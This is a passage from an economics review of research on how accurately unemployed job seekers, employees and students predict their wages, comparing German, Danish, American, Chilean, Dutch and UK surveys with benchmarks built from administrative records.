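| Person's own later wage as the benchmark | – | 0.54 |

For the second row, the researchers built another benchmark that leaves out the last wage and used this benchmark as an instrument for the main one. This removes any link between the main benchmark and beliefs that arises only because the main benchmark includes the last wage.

The third row deals with people who ticked the wrong industry or salary bracket. The researchers calculated each person's benchmark and last wage twice, once from the survey answers and once from the administrative data, and used each version as an instrument for the other. The slope should have risen if wrong answers had been flattening it, but it fell slightly, perhaps because errors in the reported last wage had been pushing it towards one.

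Using a person's own later wage as the benchmark tests for private information, because that wage reflects whatever the person knew and the records did not. Altmann and colleagues point out that the resulting slope, 0.54, is very close to their main estimate of 0.48. But a single later wage depends partly on luck, and that noise should have pulled the slope well below 0.48, so something else must have raised it. Some people probably knew more about their own prospects than the seven characteristics could capture, and others may have held out for the wage they expected.

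## How accurate are unemployed people about their next wage?

Unemployed Germans expected to earn considerably more than similar people did. The 5,376 respondents studied by Caliendo and colleagues expected to take home €1,407 a month on average in their next job, against a benchmark of €1,173 based on what similar people earned. The mean gap was 0.17 in logs. About 57 percent expected at least 10 percent more than their benchmark, 13 percent expected at least 10 percent less, and 30 percent were within 10 percent either way. Respondents were also too optimistic about finding work. While 89 percent thought they were likely or very likely to have a job within six months, 56 percent did.

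The tenth of respondents with the lowest benchmarks overestimated by about 36 percent, or €323 a month, and the tenth with the highest benchmarks by about 6 percent, or €214. This drop in the percentage error is consistent with the slope of 0.74, which is below 1. The €214 is large for a 6 percent error, probably because a few very high answers raise an average in euros more than an average in logs. In each of 20 equal groups sorted by benchmark, the average expectation was above the average benchmark.

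People with low benchmarks also disagreed more with one another. Caliendo and colleagues take this as a sign that these people were less certain about their wages. However, people can disagree widely even when each of them feels sure, and asking each person for a single number doesn't show how certain they are.

### Job seekers expected a raise where the benchmark predicted a cut

The German respondents expected to earn 5.1 percent more than in their last job, while the benchmark was 12.1 percent below their last wage. Together these figures make up the 17 percent gap, most of which is a pay cut that respondents did not expect. Jana fits this pattern if her last job paid €1,430 net, since she expects €1,500 (5 percent more) and people like her get €1,300 (9 percent less).

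Anchoring was stronger among people with a predicted loss than among people with a predicted gain. For predicted losses, the slope between expected and predicted wage changes was 0.66, so people who faced a loss 10 points larger expected a loss only 6.6 points larger on average. For predicted gains, the slope was 1.07.

Caliendo and colleagues describe the beliefs of people with predicted gains as relatively accurate, but a slope can be near one even if everyone is too optimistic by a similar amount. If the two lines meet where the predicted change is zero, the averages above imply that people predicted to match their old wage were hoping for roughly 10 percent more.

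### Danish job seekers were nearly right on average

In late 2023, Altmann and colleagues asked 9,247 unemployed Danes what workers who matched them on seven characteristics had earned on average when they started a new full-time job. The average guess was 2 percent too high, but individual guesses were much less accurate. A quarter guessed more than 15 percent too high, a fifth guessed more than 15 percent too low, and only about a tenth came within 2.5 percent.

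Danes who had worked full-time believed that similar workers' pay had not changed on average between their old and new jobs. Anchoring was stronger for losses than for gains here too, with an overall slope of 0.49. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses underestimated them by about 28 percent, while the tenth with the largest predicted gains underestimated them by about 6 percent.

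### Why 17 percent in one study and 2 percent in the other?

The two surveys differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Time of survey | 2007–08 | 2023 |
| Wage in the question | Own next job | New jobs of similar workers |
| Type of pay | Net | Gross, without pension contributions |
| Time since job loss | 7 to 14 weeks | 6.6 months on average |
| Benchmark | LASSO prediction | Average of a cell |
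| Average overestimate | 17% | 2% |

People may be more optimistic about their own wages than about other people's. Altmann and colleagues can test this because they also asked respondents what wage they themselves would be offered. Among people who had not seen the benchmark, this figure was only 1.3 percent above their guess for similar workers, and two-thirds put the two figures within 10 percent of each other. Their optimism about their own wage was therefore about 3 percent. The true difference may be larger, since respondents had just guessed a wage for similar workers and may have stayed close to it. The German interviewers asked about the respondent's next job without mentioning other workers.

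The results depend little on how the benchmark is built. Caliendo and colleagues recalculated the German gap with different training years, a shorter window for finding work and rounded benchmarks, and it stayed between 0.153 and 0.173. The Danish averages are not adjusted for inflation, which can only make Danes look more optimistic than they were.

Taxes are a more serious problem, though the treatment of married couples is not the main one, since the gap was still 0.155 among unmarried Germans. The survey and the records may measure pay differently for everyone. In the records, the respondents' last jobs paid €1,726 gross on average. The new jobs of those who found work paid €1,782 gross, which the researchers converted to €1,190 net. At the same rate, the last jobs paid about €1,150 net. But if €1,407 is 5 percent more than people earned before, they had earned about €1,340. That figure,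 which probably comes from the respondents themselves, is about 16 percent higher than the records suggest.

If people overstate their take-home pay by a similar margin when they forecast, much of the German gap comes from measuring pay in two different ways rather than from misjudged prospects. The same problem could affect the predicted 12 percent cut. The close match between the benchmark and the wages that people later earned doesn't rule this out, because both figures went through the same conversion.

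Drahs, Haywood and Schiprowski (2018) ran into this problem with the same survey. In *Job Search with Subjective Wage Expectations*, they report that 1,118 people, 15 percent of their starting sample, gave a net last wage above the gross wage in the records, perhaps partly because sick leave and maternity leave lower some recorded wages. They dropped these people and anyone whose last job had paid less than €631 net. To convert later wages between gross and net, they used the tax rules and the net and gross figures available for each person's last job.

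On this basis, job seekers earned about 10 percent less than they had expected. Drahs and colleagues compared forecasts with people's own later wages, so they could include only people who found work. That probably doesn't explain their lower figure, because Caliendo and colleagues found a gap of 0.162 even among job finders. The exclusions and the different conversion are more likely reasons.

That still leaves an average overestimate of 10 percent in Germany, against 2 or 3 percent in Denmark. Some of the difference may reflect the size of the pay cuts. If people expect roughly their last wage, they will overestimate, on average, by about the size of the average cut. Danes who had worked full-time expected no change, and the sample as a whole overestimated by only 2 percent, so their benchmarks must have been only a few percent below their last wages. Across all Danes who found work between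 2013 and 2022, the cut was 9 percent. The same tendency to expect the last wage would produce more optimism in a group that faced larger cuts.

The results may also depend on who answered the survey. Only 15.8 percent of the invited Danes completed it. About half of the final sample had a university degree, compared with 40 percent of all unemployed Danes, and the sample had been out of work for an average of 6.6 months, compared with 12 months for all unemployed Danes. People who had been unemployed for at least six months made larger misjudgements, so a more representative sample might have been less accurate. By the same reasoning, the Germans should have been fairly accurate, because they had all lost their jobs recently.

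Each country has only one survey, and the two are about 15 years apart, so we can't tell whether the results differ because of the country or the year. The financial crisis, at least, is unlikely to explain the difference, since Germans who lost their jobs in 2007–08 earned about the same when they found work again as those who had lost theirs in the two years before.

### What a year without work did to expectations

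Caliendo and colleagues interviewed 459 of their respondents again a year after the job loss, when they were still unemployed and looking for work. The distribution of expected wages had hardly changed. To estimate what these people could now earn, the researchers predicted the wages of people in the records who had been out of work for at least 12 months. This benchmark was about 6 percent lower than the first one, so average optimism had grown.

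People who had initially overestimated their next wage by 10 percent more than others lowered their expectations by 2.6 percent more. Those who had overestimated by less than 17 percent raised theirs, so only the extreme optimists seem to have learned that their expectations were too high.

Noise alone can produce this pattern. Suppose four people expect €1,400 in both interviews, but each recorded answer is €100 too high or too low by chance. In the first interview, two are recorded at €1,500 and two at €1,300. In the second, one person from each pair is recorded at €1,500 and the other at €1,300, so both pairs average €1,400. The pair that first seemed optimistic appears to have lowered its expectations by €100, and the other pair appears to have raised its expectations by €100, though nobody changed their mind.

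Noise in recorded beliefs could produce the entire slope of −0.26 even if beliefs never changed. The slope between the change in recorded beliefs and initial optimism would then be minus the share of the variance in optimism that comes from noise, so noise would have to make up 26 percent of that variance. The line would also cross zero at the group's average optimism, which was 17 percent for the whole sample.

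If optimism has a standard deviation of about 0.3, that much noise would require the recorded answers to scatter by about 15 percent, or €200, around what people really expected. Rounding to the nearest hundred adds only about €30, but confusing gross with net pay, or having different working hours in mind, could add much more. Caliendo and colleagues acknowledge that noise probably exaggerates the updating, so the true response to a year of searching may be even weaker.

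The 459 are also people who did not find work, and their beliefs may differ from those of the people who did. Suppose 100 job seekers all expect €1,400 at first. Fifty soon lower their expectations to €1,250, and 45 of them find jobs. The other fifty still expect €1,400, and 30 of them find jobs. A year later, 25 people are still looking, and 20 of them still expect €1,400. A researcher who interviews only these 25 will conclude that 80 percent of job seekers don't revise their expectations, although half of the original 100 did.

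Drahs and colleagues compared people whose first interviews happened to fall at different times, from 5 to 12 weeks after they lost their jobs, and found no difference in expectations relative to the last wage. Few people had left the sample by then, but seven weeks is a short time to learn. The researchers also looked at 628 people who were still unemployed after a year. The average and median changes in expectations were zero, and more than 30 percent gave exactly the same figure as before. These people come from the same survey as the 459, so this is not independent confirmation. But if the answers were noise, people would rarely repeat the same number a year later.

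People who found work within four months earned 2 to 3 percent less than in their last job, and those who took more than a year earned 10 to 20 percent less. Part of this gap may reflect differences between people who find work quickly and those who take longer. Drahs and colleagues fitted a model of job search to the data and estimated that wage offers fall by 1.2 percent a month, while job seekers expect no fall. The model also implies that people overestimate the general level of offers by 7 percent. By these estimates, someone who finds work after five months would earn about 13 percent less than expected, with almost half of the shortfall due to the fall in offers during the search.

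### The wages people hold out for

American evidence on reservation wages points in a similar direction. Krueger and Mueller (2016), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, interviewed unemployed workers in New Jersey every week for up to 24 weeks. In the 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that reservation wages fell by 0.05 to 0.14 percent a week. At those rates, a person who wanted at least $1,000 a week at the start would still want $966 to $988 after 24 weeks.

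Krueger and Mueller compared the answers with a model that calculates the lowest wage a job seeker should accept. By that standard, reservation wages started too high and fell too slowly. They suggest that many workers persistently misjudge their prospects or anchor on their previous wage. Brunel reports in *What Determines the "Reservation Wage" of Unemployed Workers?*, a summary of the research, that people with savings of more than $10,000 lowered their demands as the money ran out. Those who lived on unemployment benefits alone did not, even when the benefits were about to end.

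New Jersey was an unusual setting because benefits there could last up to 99 weeks. For *Reservation Wages Revisited*, Davis and Krolikowski (2024) surveyed benefit recipients in Illinois in 2018 and 2019, when the limit was 26 weeks.

| | Survey answers in Illinois | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reservation wage compared with last wage | 4% lower | 25% lower |
| Decline per week | 0.3% | 0.6% |

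Reservation wages fell about three times as fast as in New Jersey. The model predicts a faster fall when benefits end sooner, but reservation wages again started too high and fell too slowly compared with the model. This conclusion depends on the model, which treats workers as identical before they start searching and leaves out savings. Adding savings or learning would make the model's reservation wages fall even faster, so leaving them out doesn't explain why actual reservation wages fell so slowly.

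Davis and Krolikowski also asked people at the start how their reservation wages would change if they stayed unemployed. Respondents expected a decline of 0.3 to 0.4 percent a week, close to the actual decline, though their initial reservation wages were high. Those who stayed unemployed had predicted much the same decline as those who left unemployment. This suggests that the people who remain in such samples are not unusually stubborn, at least about the wages they demand, which weakens one objection to the German result.

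### Missing information or wishful thinking?

Caliendo and colleagues consider two explanations for optimism. Job seekers may lack information about what people in their position earn and use their last wage as a clue. Or they may hold motivated beliefs, which people keep because the beliefs are pleasant or help them keep searching.

If people lack information, supplying it should change their expectations, and it did in an experiment by Altmann and colleagues. Respondents who had guessed the average more than 15 percent too high lowered the forecast of their own next offer by 3.8 percent after seeing the true figure, compared with similar people who did not see it. Those who had guessed more than 15 percent too low raised their forecast by about 5 percent. People who had guessed correctly did not change theirs. Danish job advertisements usually leave out the pay, so someone could search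 for months without learning these figures.

Experience seems to teach people a little. Germans who had been unemployed at least twice in the previous two years were about 2.5 percentage points less optimistic than similar people with no such spell, a small part of the 17-point gap. In Illinois, workers whose last wage had been unusually high for people with their characteristics lowered their reservation wages fastest, while those with unusually low last wages hardly lowered theirs. Davis and Krolikowski note that this fits some models of learning, in which workers gradually discover that their old wage was partly luck.

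The case for motivated beliefs starts from the lopsided anchoring. People mostly failed to foresee wage losses, but if they were simply using their last wage as a clue, they should underestimate gains just as much. Those with the worst prospects, who have the most to gain from a comforting belief, were also the most optimistic. However, a lack of information could also make the errors lopsided. A cook who took a badly paid job after moving to a new town may know from his earlier jobs that he was underpaid, while a cook who loses a good job for the first time has no experience of how unemployment affects pay.

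Caliendo and colleagues also cite the people who kept their expectations after a year of searching, although they had probably received discouraging signals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a job seeker who gets only rejections learns that offers are rare but not how much they would pay.

Researchers compared job seekers in neighbouring German districts whose employment offices differ in how often they cut the benefits of people who don't search hard enough. Where the sanction rate was 10 percentage points higher, people sent about 10 percent more applications and expected wages 1.8 percent higher relative to their benchmarks. One might have expected lower wage expectations instead, since the threat of losing benefits should make people less choosy.

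People under pressure may talk themselves into optimism to keep going, or they may expect more applications to bring better offers. If every offer is equally likely to be €1,200 or €1,600, one offer averages €1,400 and the better of two averages €1,500. But actual wages did not rise. In a larger sample from the records, they were 0.9 percent lower where sanctions were more common. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of 1.8 percent. The extra optimism was therefore unjustified, though people may sincerely have overrated what more applications would achieve.

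Theories of motivated beliefs predict that people forget or suppress bad news to protect a rosy view of their prospects. Altmann and colleagues could check this by surveying people again one to two weeks later. Among the Danes who answered both surveys, the strong optimists' downward revision lasted almost in full. The strong pessimists' upward revision faded somewhat, though the change could be due to chance. This pattern is the opposite of what the theories predict.

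Respondents in both groups changed their own forecasts by only 12 to 34 percent of the difference between their earlier guess and the true average. They may have resisted the new information, but a small change may also have been sensible, because the average explains less than a third of the variation in what individual Danes went on to earn.

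## How accurate are employed workers about pay elsewhere and their own future earnings?

Jana's former colleague Lena still has her job and earns €2,400 a month before tax. Her outside option, as economists call it, is the job she would get if she had to leave and the wage it would pay. Her belief about that wage matters even if she never leaves, because an employee who thinks she could earn more elsewhere is more likely to look for another job or ask for a raise. The belief is hard to check because Lena may stay where she is for another 20 years, whereas most job seekers eventually find a wage to compare with their forecast.

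Following people who change jobs does not solve the problem, because many of them move only when somebody offers them more. Suppose ten of Lena's colleagues look around. Eight find nothing better and stay, and two leave for 15 percent more pay. A researcher who looked only at the two movers would conclude that pay elsewhere is 15 percent higher, but most of the ten would gain nothing if they all had to leave. A good benchmark therefore needs workers who were forced to leave.

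### A question about losing your job

In 2019, Jäger and colleagues added a five-minute set of questions to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Interviewers asked employees to imagine that they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation, then asked whether the new job would pay more, the same or less overall. People who expected a change picked a range in euros, and the researchers used its midpoint. If Lena answered "more" and chose €100 to €200, they would add €150 to her current €2,400 and record an expected wage of €2,550, a gain of about 6 percent.

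In 2018, the survey asked its respondents for permission to link their answers to employment records. The researchers used names, birth dates and addresses to find 87 percent of those who agreed. This left 558 people, of whom 514 are in the main analysis.

On average, employees expected to lose 1.2 percent. The median expectation was no change, a tenth expected to lose 15 percent or more, and a tenth expected to gain at least 12 percent. Jäger and colleagues tried other wordings in a separate online survey to see whether the original wording had produced this cluster at zero. Answers spread out more when "the same pay" was not an option, but the median stayed close to zero in every version.

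### Coworkers who went through unemployment

Firms pay similar workers quite different wages, so the pay of people who leave the same firm tends to change in the same direction. If Lena's employer pays badly, her former coworkers' new wages are a rough guide to what she could earn elsewhere. The researchers looked up everyone who had left each respondent's firm between 2015 and 2019, then tried to identify those who had not chosen to leave.

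In Germany, people who quit voluntarily must normally wait 12 weeks for unemployment benefit, so someone who draws it sooner has probably lost the job. The researchers selected coworkers who started drawing benefit within 12 weeks, later joined another firm, and worked full-time in both jobs. These people earned 2 percent more on average in their new jobs, compared with 8 percent more for everyone who changed employers.

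A gain of 2 percent is still surprising for people who lost their jobs, since studies of mass layoffs in Germany usually find losses. Jäger and colleagues suggest this is partly because their leavers include people from small firms and people who had not been there long, while the layoff studies concentrate on long-serving staff at large firms. They also suggest that the unusually strong German labour market in those years played a part.

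The selection is imperfect because people who receive notice and find a new job before the old one ends never draw benefit, and they may do better than those who do. The benchmark also covers only full-time jobs, although 27 percent of the respondents worked part-time.

To test the benchmark, the researchers looked at respondents' past job changes. For each one, they calculated how the pay of other leavers from the same firm had changed in the preceding five years. Respondents' wage changes rose about one for one with those of their former coworkers. So former coworkers' pay changes were a good guide to differences between firms, at least for respondents who had already changed jobs.

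### How little beliefs respond to the benchmark

Employees at firms where leavers' pay rose 10 percent expected to gain about 1 percentage point more from leaving than employees at firms where leavers gained nothing. If they had known what their coworkers' experience implied, the difference would have been 10 points.

| Benchmark | Slope | Standard error | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coworkers' wage changes, uncorrected | 0.028 | 0.014 | 310 |
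| Coworkers' wage changes, after shrinkage | 0.107 | 0.040 | 206 |
| Coworkers' wage changes, split samples | 0.067 | 0.036 | 132 |
| LASSO prediction | 0.091 | 0.021 | 419 |

Shrinkage and split samples correct for chance differences between firms with few leavers. The LASSO prediction addresses another weakness, that Lena may not resemble the coworkers who lost their jobs. Jäger and colleagues trained it on all workers in Germany who had changed firms through unemployment, excluding the survey respondents. It uses each person's wage, age, sex, education, occupation, industry and time with the employer, as well as firm characteristics. It explained 43 percent of the variation in wage changes among people outside the training data.

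With only 206 respondents, the slope after shrinkage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.19, and the split-sample slope could be zero. The study can rule out a slope near one, but it can't show whether employees know almost nothing about their outside option or slightly more.

The slope was somewhat higher when Jäger and colleagues compared respondents only with similar coworkers. It reached about 0.26 for coworkers with similar earnings, but that estimate is even less certain because few firms had enough leavers in that group.

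People's answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the question in 2020, respondents whose first answer had been 10 points higher than others' gave a second answer only 2.9 points higher. The pandemic may have changed some people's prospects, but many employees probably have only a vague idea of what they could earn elsewhere. This kind of noise does not flatten the slope, however.

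### Questions with an exact answer

No benchmark can show for certain what Lena would earn elsewhere, so the researchers also asked three questions whose answers they could look up: how pay changes for a typical coworker who moves to another employer, what the typical full-time employee in the respondent's occupation earns, and what share of people in that occupation at other firms earn less than the respondent.

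| Subject of the question | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical coworker's wage change | 0.12 | −4.5% |
| Own rank in the occupation, from 0 to 100 | 0.16 | +1.5 places |
| Median wage in the occupation | 0.47 | −4.6% |

The answers about rank show the misperception most clearly. Fifty-one percent of respondents placed themselves between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their occupation, but only 20 percent belonged there. About 4 percent thought they were in the top or bottom tenth, while 18 percent actually were. Some people who said they were in the middle may have meant that they didn't know.

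The average error in rank was only 1.5 places because underestimates by well-paid people cancelled out overestimates by badly paid people. Individual errors were much larger, with a standard deviation of 29 places.

Employees knew most about their occupation's median wage, which is easier to learn about than pay at their own next job because unions, newspapers and job sites publish figures for occupations. Even so, their answers reflected only about half of the real differences between occupations. Among people with the same pay, those whose occupation had a 10 percent higher median guessed a median 4.7 percent higher.

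### Are employees too pessimistic on average?

Employees' expectations were 6.3 percent too low on average when measured against coworkers' wage changes, but the same expectations were 5.5 percent too high when measured against the LASSO prediction.

The two benchmarks differ in their average level, likely in part because they treat time with the employer differently. Respondents had been with their firms for 11 years on average, and people with long service tend to lose more when they have to move. The LASSO accounts for length of service, while the coworker average includes many people who had only recently joined.

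The benchmark's average level doesn't affect the slope, so the study is still strong evidence that employees don't know how their own prospects differ from other people's. The study doesn't establish whether German employees as a whole expect too much or too little.

### Workers in low-paying firms

The slope also implies that the employees who would gain most from leaving are much too pessimistic. To find out where they work, Jäger and colleagues ranked firms by their pay premium, which is how much more or less a firm pays a worker than other firms would.

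Economists measure a firm's pay premium with a method that Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced in 1999. It splits each person's wage into a part that follows the worker from job to job and a part that belongs to the firm. Average wages don't separate the two, since a law firm pays more than a bakery partly because it employs lawyers. Economists estimate the firm's part from people who change firms. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically gain 15 percent, and those who move from B to A typically lose 15 percent, B's premium is 15 points higher than A's.

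Among workers who had to leave their firm, those from firms with a pay premium 10 points lower did about 5.3 points better in their next job. Respondents at such firms expected to do only 1.6 points better. Employees of firms at the 24th percentile of the pay premium underestimated their outside option by about 10 points.

Workers at low-paying firms also underestimated how well coworkers did after leaving and what their occupation paid. They thought they ranked higher in their occupation than they did, so their low pay seemed normal to them.

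Low-paid employees are too pessimistic whichever benchmark the researchers use, but the average error depends on the benchmark. The results differ only for high-paying firms, where employees appear fairly accurate compared with coworkers' wage changes but too optimistic compared with the LASSO prediction.

Underestimating pay elsewhere could keep people in badly paid jobs, but people who are pessimistic for other reasons may also be more likely to accept and keep such jobs. The survey alone can't separate these explanations, although an experiment by the same researchers found that employees revised their beliefs when they learned what similar workers earned.

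A study by Reynolds of about 1,000 manual workers in New Haven between 1946 and 1948 also found that very few knew what they could earn at other plants. Jäger and colleagues suggest that this ignorance persists because people don't like to discuss their pay. Firms also have a reason not to advertise high starting wages, since their current staff might then ask for more.

### Job offers in the United States

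When an employee receives an offer from another firm, researchers can compare it with what the employee expected. *Labor Market Search With Imperfect Information and Learning* (Conlon, Pilossoph and colleagues, 2018) uses the New York Fed's labour market survey, which interviews the same people every four months for up to a year. The data cover 4,388 Americans, most of them employed, between July 2014 and November 2017. Respondents predicted the average salary of any offers they might get in the next four months, then at the next interview reported the offers they had received, including those they had turned down.

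Respondents expected $32.30 an hour on average, and the offers people received averaged $30.40. Both medians were around $25. These averages come from different groups, because many people who thought they might get an offer did not. In 545 cases, the researchers had both a forecast and a later offer for the same person. The average offer was $1.80 below the forecast, and the median offer was $0.60 below it.

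Individual errors were much larger. In a tenth of cases the offer was at least $14.60 an hour below the forecast, and in another tenth it was at least $8.20 above. Some of this spread is luck. The researchers dropped cases with gaps of more than $48 an hour, so the true spread is probably wider unless those were all typing mistakes.

People were much worse at predicting whether they would get an offer at all. On average they put the chance at 32 percent, but only 19 percent received one. Unemployed respondents put their chance at 61 percent, although they received offers about as often as employed people did.

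Conlon and colleagues also found that offers rose about one for one with forecasts. Both this result and the German slope of 0.1 can hold, though they seem to contradict each other.

| Current wage | Expected offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $12 |
| $15 | $15 | $18 |
| $45 | $45 | $42 |
| $45 | $45 | $48 |

In the American test, wage offers rise one for one with forecasts. People who expect $15 receive $15 on average, and people who expect $45 receive $45. Knowing your current wage is enough to do well on this test, because wages differ so much between people. The German test removes the current wage to measure what else people know. The pay changes workers expected did not predict the changes they could have had (the slope between the two is zero).

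The Americans did learn from their offers. When an offer was $1 higher than someone had expected, their next forecast was 47 cents higher. Noise in the forecasts could exaggerate this response, so the researchers repeated the estimate with an even earlier forecast as an instrument. The response was still 44 cents.

Respondents may have revised their forecasts too much. They had also stated how uncertain they were about future offers, and from these answers the researchers calculated that someone who followed Bayes' rule would raise the forecast by only about 16 cents. An unusually good offer is often partly luck, but people seem to have treated it as a reliable sign of what they were worth. The truck drivers who forecast their weekly miles, by contrast, learned too slowly. One possible reason is that job offers are rarer and more memorable than disappointing weeks on the road.

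### Household income over 25 years

Researchers use forecasts of income growth to test whether people know where their earnings are heading. *Overpersistence Bias in Individual Income Expectations and Its Aggregate Implications* (Rozsypal and Schlafmann, 2023) uses the Michigan Surveys of Consumers, which cover about 500 American households a month, a third of which are interviewed again six months later. Respondents say by what percentage they expect their income to change over the next 12 months. The study covers 1986 to 2013, so its results don't depend on a single recession or boom.

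Forecasts are hard to compare with actual income because the survey asks about income in the previous calendar year. A household first interviewed in January 2002 makes a forecast for 2002 but reports its 2001 income in both interviews, so the survey never records its 2002 income. A household first interviewed in July 2002 reports its 2001 income then and its 2002 income in January 2003. But its forecast covers July 2002 to June 2003, so only the first half of the forecast period overlaps with the income it reports.

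Rozsypal and Schlafmann estimated the missing income changes from similar households. For the January household, they used the 2001 to 2002 income growth reported by households that started in the second half of 2002 and resembled it in income, age, education, family and region. They also matched households on their income forecasts, so that the estimate would reflect any information the forecasts contained about a household's prospects. This gave them 58,369 forecast errors.

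| Household income | Expected minus realised growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −7.2 |
| Second fifth | −3.7 |
| Middle fifth | −1.9 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.0 |
| Highest fifth | +1.6 |

Rozsypal and Schlafmann found that poorer households were too pessimistic about their income growth and the richest were slightly too optimistic, even after controlling for age, education and other characteristics. The use of estimated incomes doesn't explain this pattern, because the differences between rich and poor were even larger among the 2,805 households that entered the survey in July and reported their own growth directly. The pattern was weaker after 2000, when the gap between the lowest and middle income fifths shrank from 5.2 points to 3.1.

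Rozsypal and Schlafmann argue that people expect their current position to last longer than it does. A household with an unusually low income often had a bad year, through illness or a spell without work, and tends to recover. A household with an unusually high income often had a bonus or a lot of overtime that won't recur. Both expect their income to move back towards normal, but by less than it does. Households at all income levels were also too pessimistic about the economy. The researchers show that these two mistakes together can reproduce the errors in all five groups, though they don't claim that theirs is the only possible explanation.

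Misreported income could also produce the pattern in the table, even if every forecast were right. Suppose a household earns $40,000 in both years and correctly expects no change, but mistakenly reports $36,000 in the first interview. The researcher puts it in too low an income group, and its income seems to grow by 11 percent, so its forecast looks 11 points too pessimistic. Likewise, a household that overstates its first income looks too optimistic. Researchers could use tax records to measure how much of the pattern comes from such mistakes.

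Evidence that doesn't sort people by reported income doesn't have this problem. In the New York Fed data that D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues analysed, people without a college degree were too pessimistic about their earnings, while graduates were not. This supports the idea that lower earners are too pessimistic, although the risk of losing a job may explain part of the difference.

Low-paid Germans who had lost their jobs, by contrast, expected too much. Both errors may arise because people expect their pay to stay close to what it has been. That would make someone who has just lost a good job too optimistic and someone having a bad year too pessimistic.

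### Raises in the same job

Household income depends on many things, including a partner's pay and changes of job. Koşar and van der Klaauw isolate the growth employees expect in their own earnings if they stay in the same job. They ask employees to suppose that in 12 months they will be in the same job at the same place, working the same hours. Respondents then divide 100 percent among ten possible outcomes, from a fall in earnings of 12 percent or more to a rise of 12 percent or more. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and use its mean as the expected growth in earnings.

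Across 117,397 answers between June 2013 and December 2022, expected growth averaged 3.1 percent, with a median of 2.5 percent. Expected growth fell with age, from about 4 percent a year at 25 to about 2 percent at 65. Younger workers' expectations also varied more. A quarter of them expected at least 6 percent, and another quarter expected less than 1 percent.

Most people thought they could predict their raise quite closely. For half of the respondents, the middle 50 percent of their forecast probabilities fell within a range of 1.5 percentage points or less. But on average, respondents gave a 6 percent chance to a raise of more than 12 percent.

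To judge how accurate these expectations are, researchers would need to know the raises of people who stayed in the same job with the same hours. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who get good raises are more likely to stay. Excluding employees who expected 3 percent, were offered nothing and left would make the remaining forecasts look too low.

There is some evidence that the answers are meaningful. People whose household income varied by more than 15 percent from month to month gave forecasts about twice as wide as those whose income varied by less than 5 percent. Respondents who had given higher chances of quitting or losing their job were also more likely to do so.

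Koşar and van der Klaauw also asked how respondents' forecasts would change if their earnings had grown faster or more slowly over the past year. The forecasts changed little, so people don't expect an unusual raise to be followed by another. This is compatible with the finding that households expect their current position to last too long, because that finding is about the level of earnings, not their growth. Suppose a man's pay rises from $40,000 to $44,000 and he expects an ordinary raise next year. He doesn't expect the 10 percent growth to continue, but he does expect to keep the extra $4,000. If part of that money came from overtime that is about to end, his forecast will be too high.

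## How accurate are students about what they will earn?

Job seekers and employees tend to expect a wage close to their current or last one. But most students have never earned a full-time wage, and researchers ask them about pay years in the future. For example, a researcher may ask a 20-year-old history student what she will earn at 30.

Nora's answer is hard to check. A researcher who can't wait ten years has to compare it with what 30-year-olds earn now. That benchmark will be about 10 percent too low if pay grows 1 percent a year faster than prices. Nora may also drop out, whereas the history graduates in the records all finished. Researchers sometimes ask about paths she didn't take, such as what she would earn if she had studied economics, and nobody will ever observe those wages.

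### What graduates earn now

Researchers can check students' knowledge of wages without waiting for future earnings by asking what graduates currently earn. Betts (1996), in *What do Students Know about Wages?*, asked undergraduates in San Diego to estimate national average salaries for several types of workers. The median student was off by about 20 percent. High and low guesses largely cancelled out, so the average error was −6 percent. However, Jerrim (2008), in *Wage Expectations of UK Students*, says the same study found that students overestimate starting pay by 10 percent. The wide spread of the guesses is therefore better established than the direction of the average error.

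Betts found that students did more than half of their learning about salaries in the fourth year, probably because that is when they start looking for work. By then it is too late for the information to affect their choice of subject. Jiang and Zen (2023), in *Information Asymmetry in Job Search*, found that final-year students at Berkeley still made some errors.

In 2010, Wiswall and Zafar asked 488 New York University undergraduates what 30-year-old graduates in various fields earned on average in full-time work (*Determinants of College Major Choice*, 2011). Compared with figures from two national surveys, the guesses for economics and business graduates were 31 percent too high for women and 17 percent too high for men, while those for engineering and computer science were too low on average.

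Individual guesses varied widely. For women with engineering or computer science degrees, the median guess was 10 percent too low, but a tenth of students guessed at least 33 percent too high and another tenth at least 47 percent too low. Some answers must have been careless, because at least one student in 20 put average earnings for men with economics or business degrees at $10,000 or less, which is less than a full-time job pays at the federal minimum wage.

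In every field, the students expected to earn more than the average graduate. That may have been realistic, since their test scores were around the 93rd percentile. Students whose estimate of the average graduate's earnings was 10 percent higher expected only about 3 percent more for themselves, so correcting a student's idea of the average might not change her own forecast much.

Students' guesses about earnings from a particular degree programme can be much less accurate. In *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman compared the beliefs of Chilean college applicants with the earnings of past graduates. Low-income applicants with weak school results who applied to low-earning programmes overestimated past graduates' earnings by more than 100 percent. High achievers' estimates were right on average.

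Part of the Chilean error may come from who applies. Suppose a programme's graduates earn €1,000 a month, and half of all school leavers think the graduates earn €600 while the other half think they earn €1,400. The average guess is right, but if only those who believe the higher figure apply, the applicants overestimate by 40 percent. Low-earning programmes are especially likely to attract people who overestimate the pay, because those who know the true figure have less reason to apply.

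### First salaries

Dutch students predicted their own starting pay well. Webbink and Hartog (2004), in *Can students predict starting salaries? Yes!*, compared students' expected starting salaries with what the same people earned four years later and found hardly any systematic error.

Jerrim doubts that this result applies to students in general. Only 676 of the original 3,845 students had complete data, and those with missing wages came mainly from groups that probably earned less. If they had expected the same wages as everyone else, the full group would have been too optimistic.

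For the UK, Jerrim used two larger surveys. One asked 2,744 students in England and Wales in early 2005 what they expected to earn in their first job. The other tried to reach everyone who graduated that year, about six months after they finished, and around 80 percent replied. Jerrim could not match individuals across the surveys, but could compare expectations and pay within the same generation. He concluded that full-time students overestimate their starting salary, by an amount that varies with their subject.

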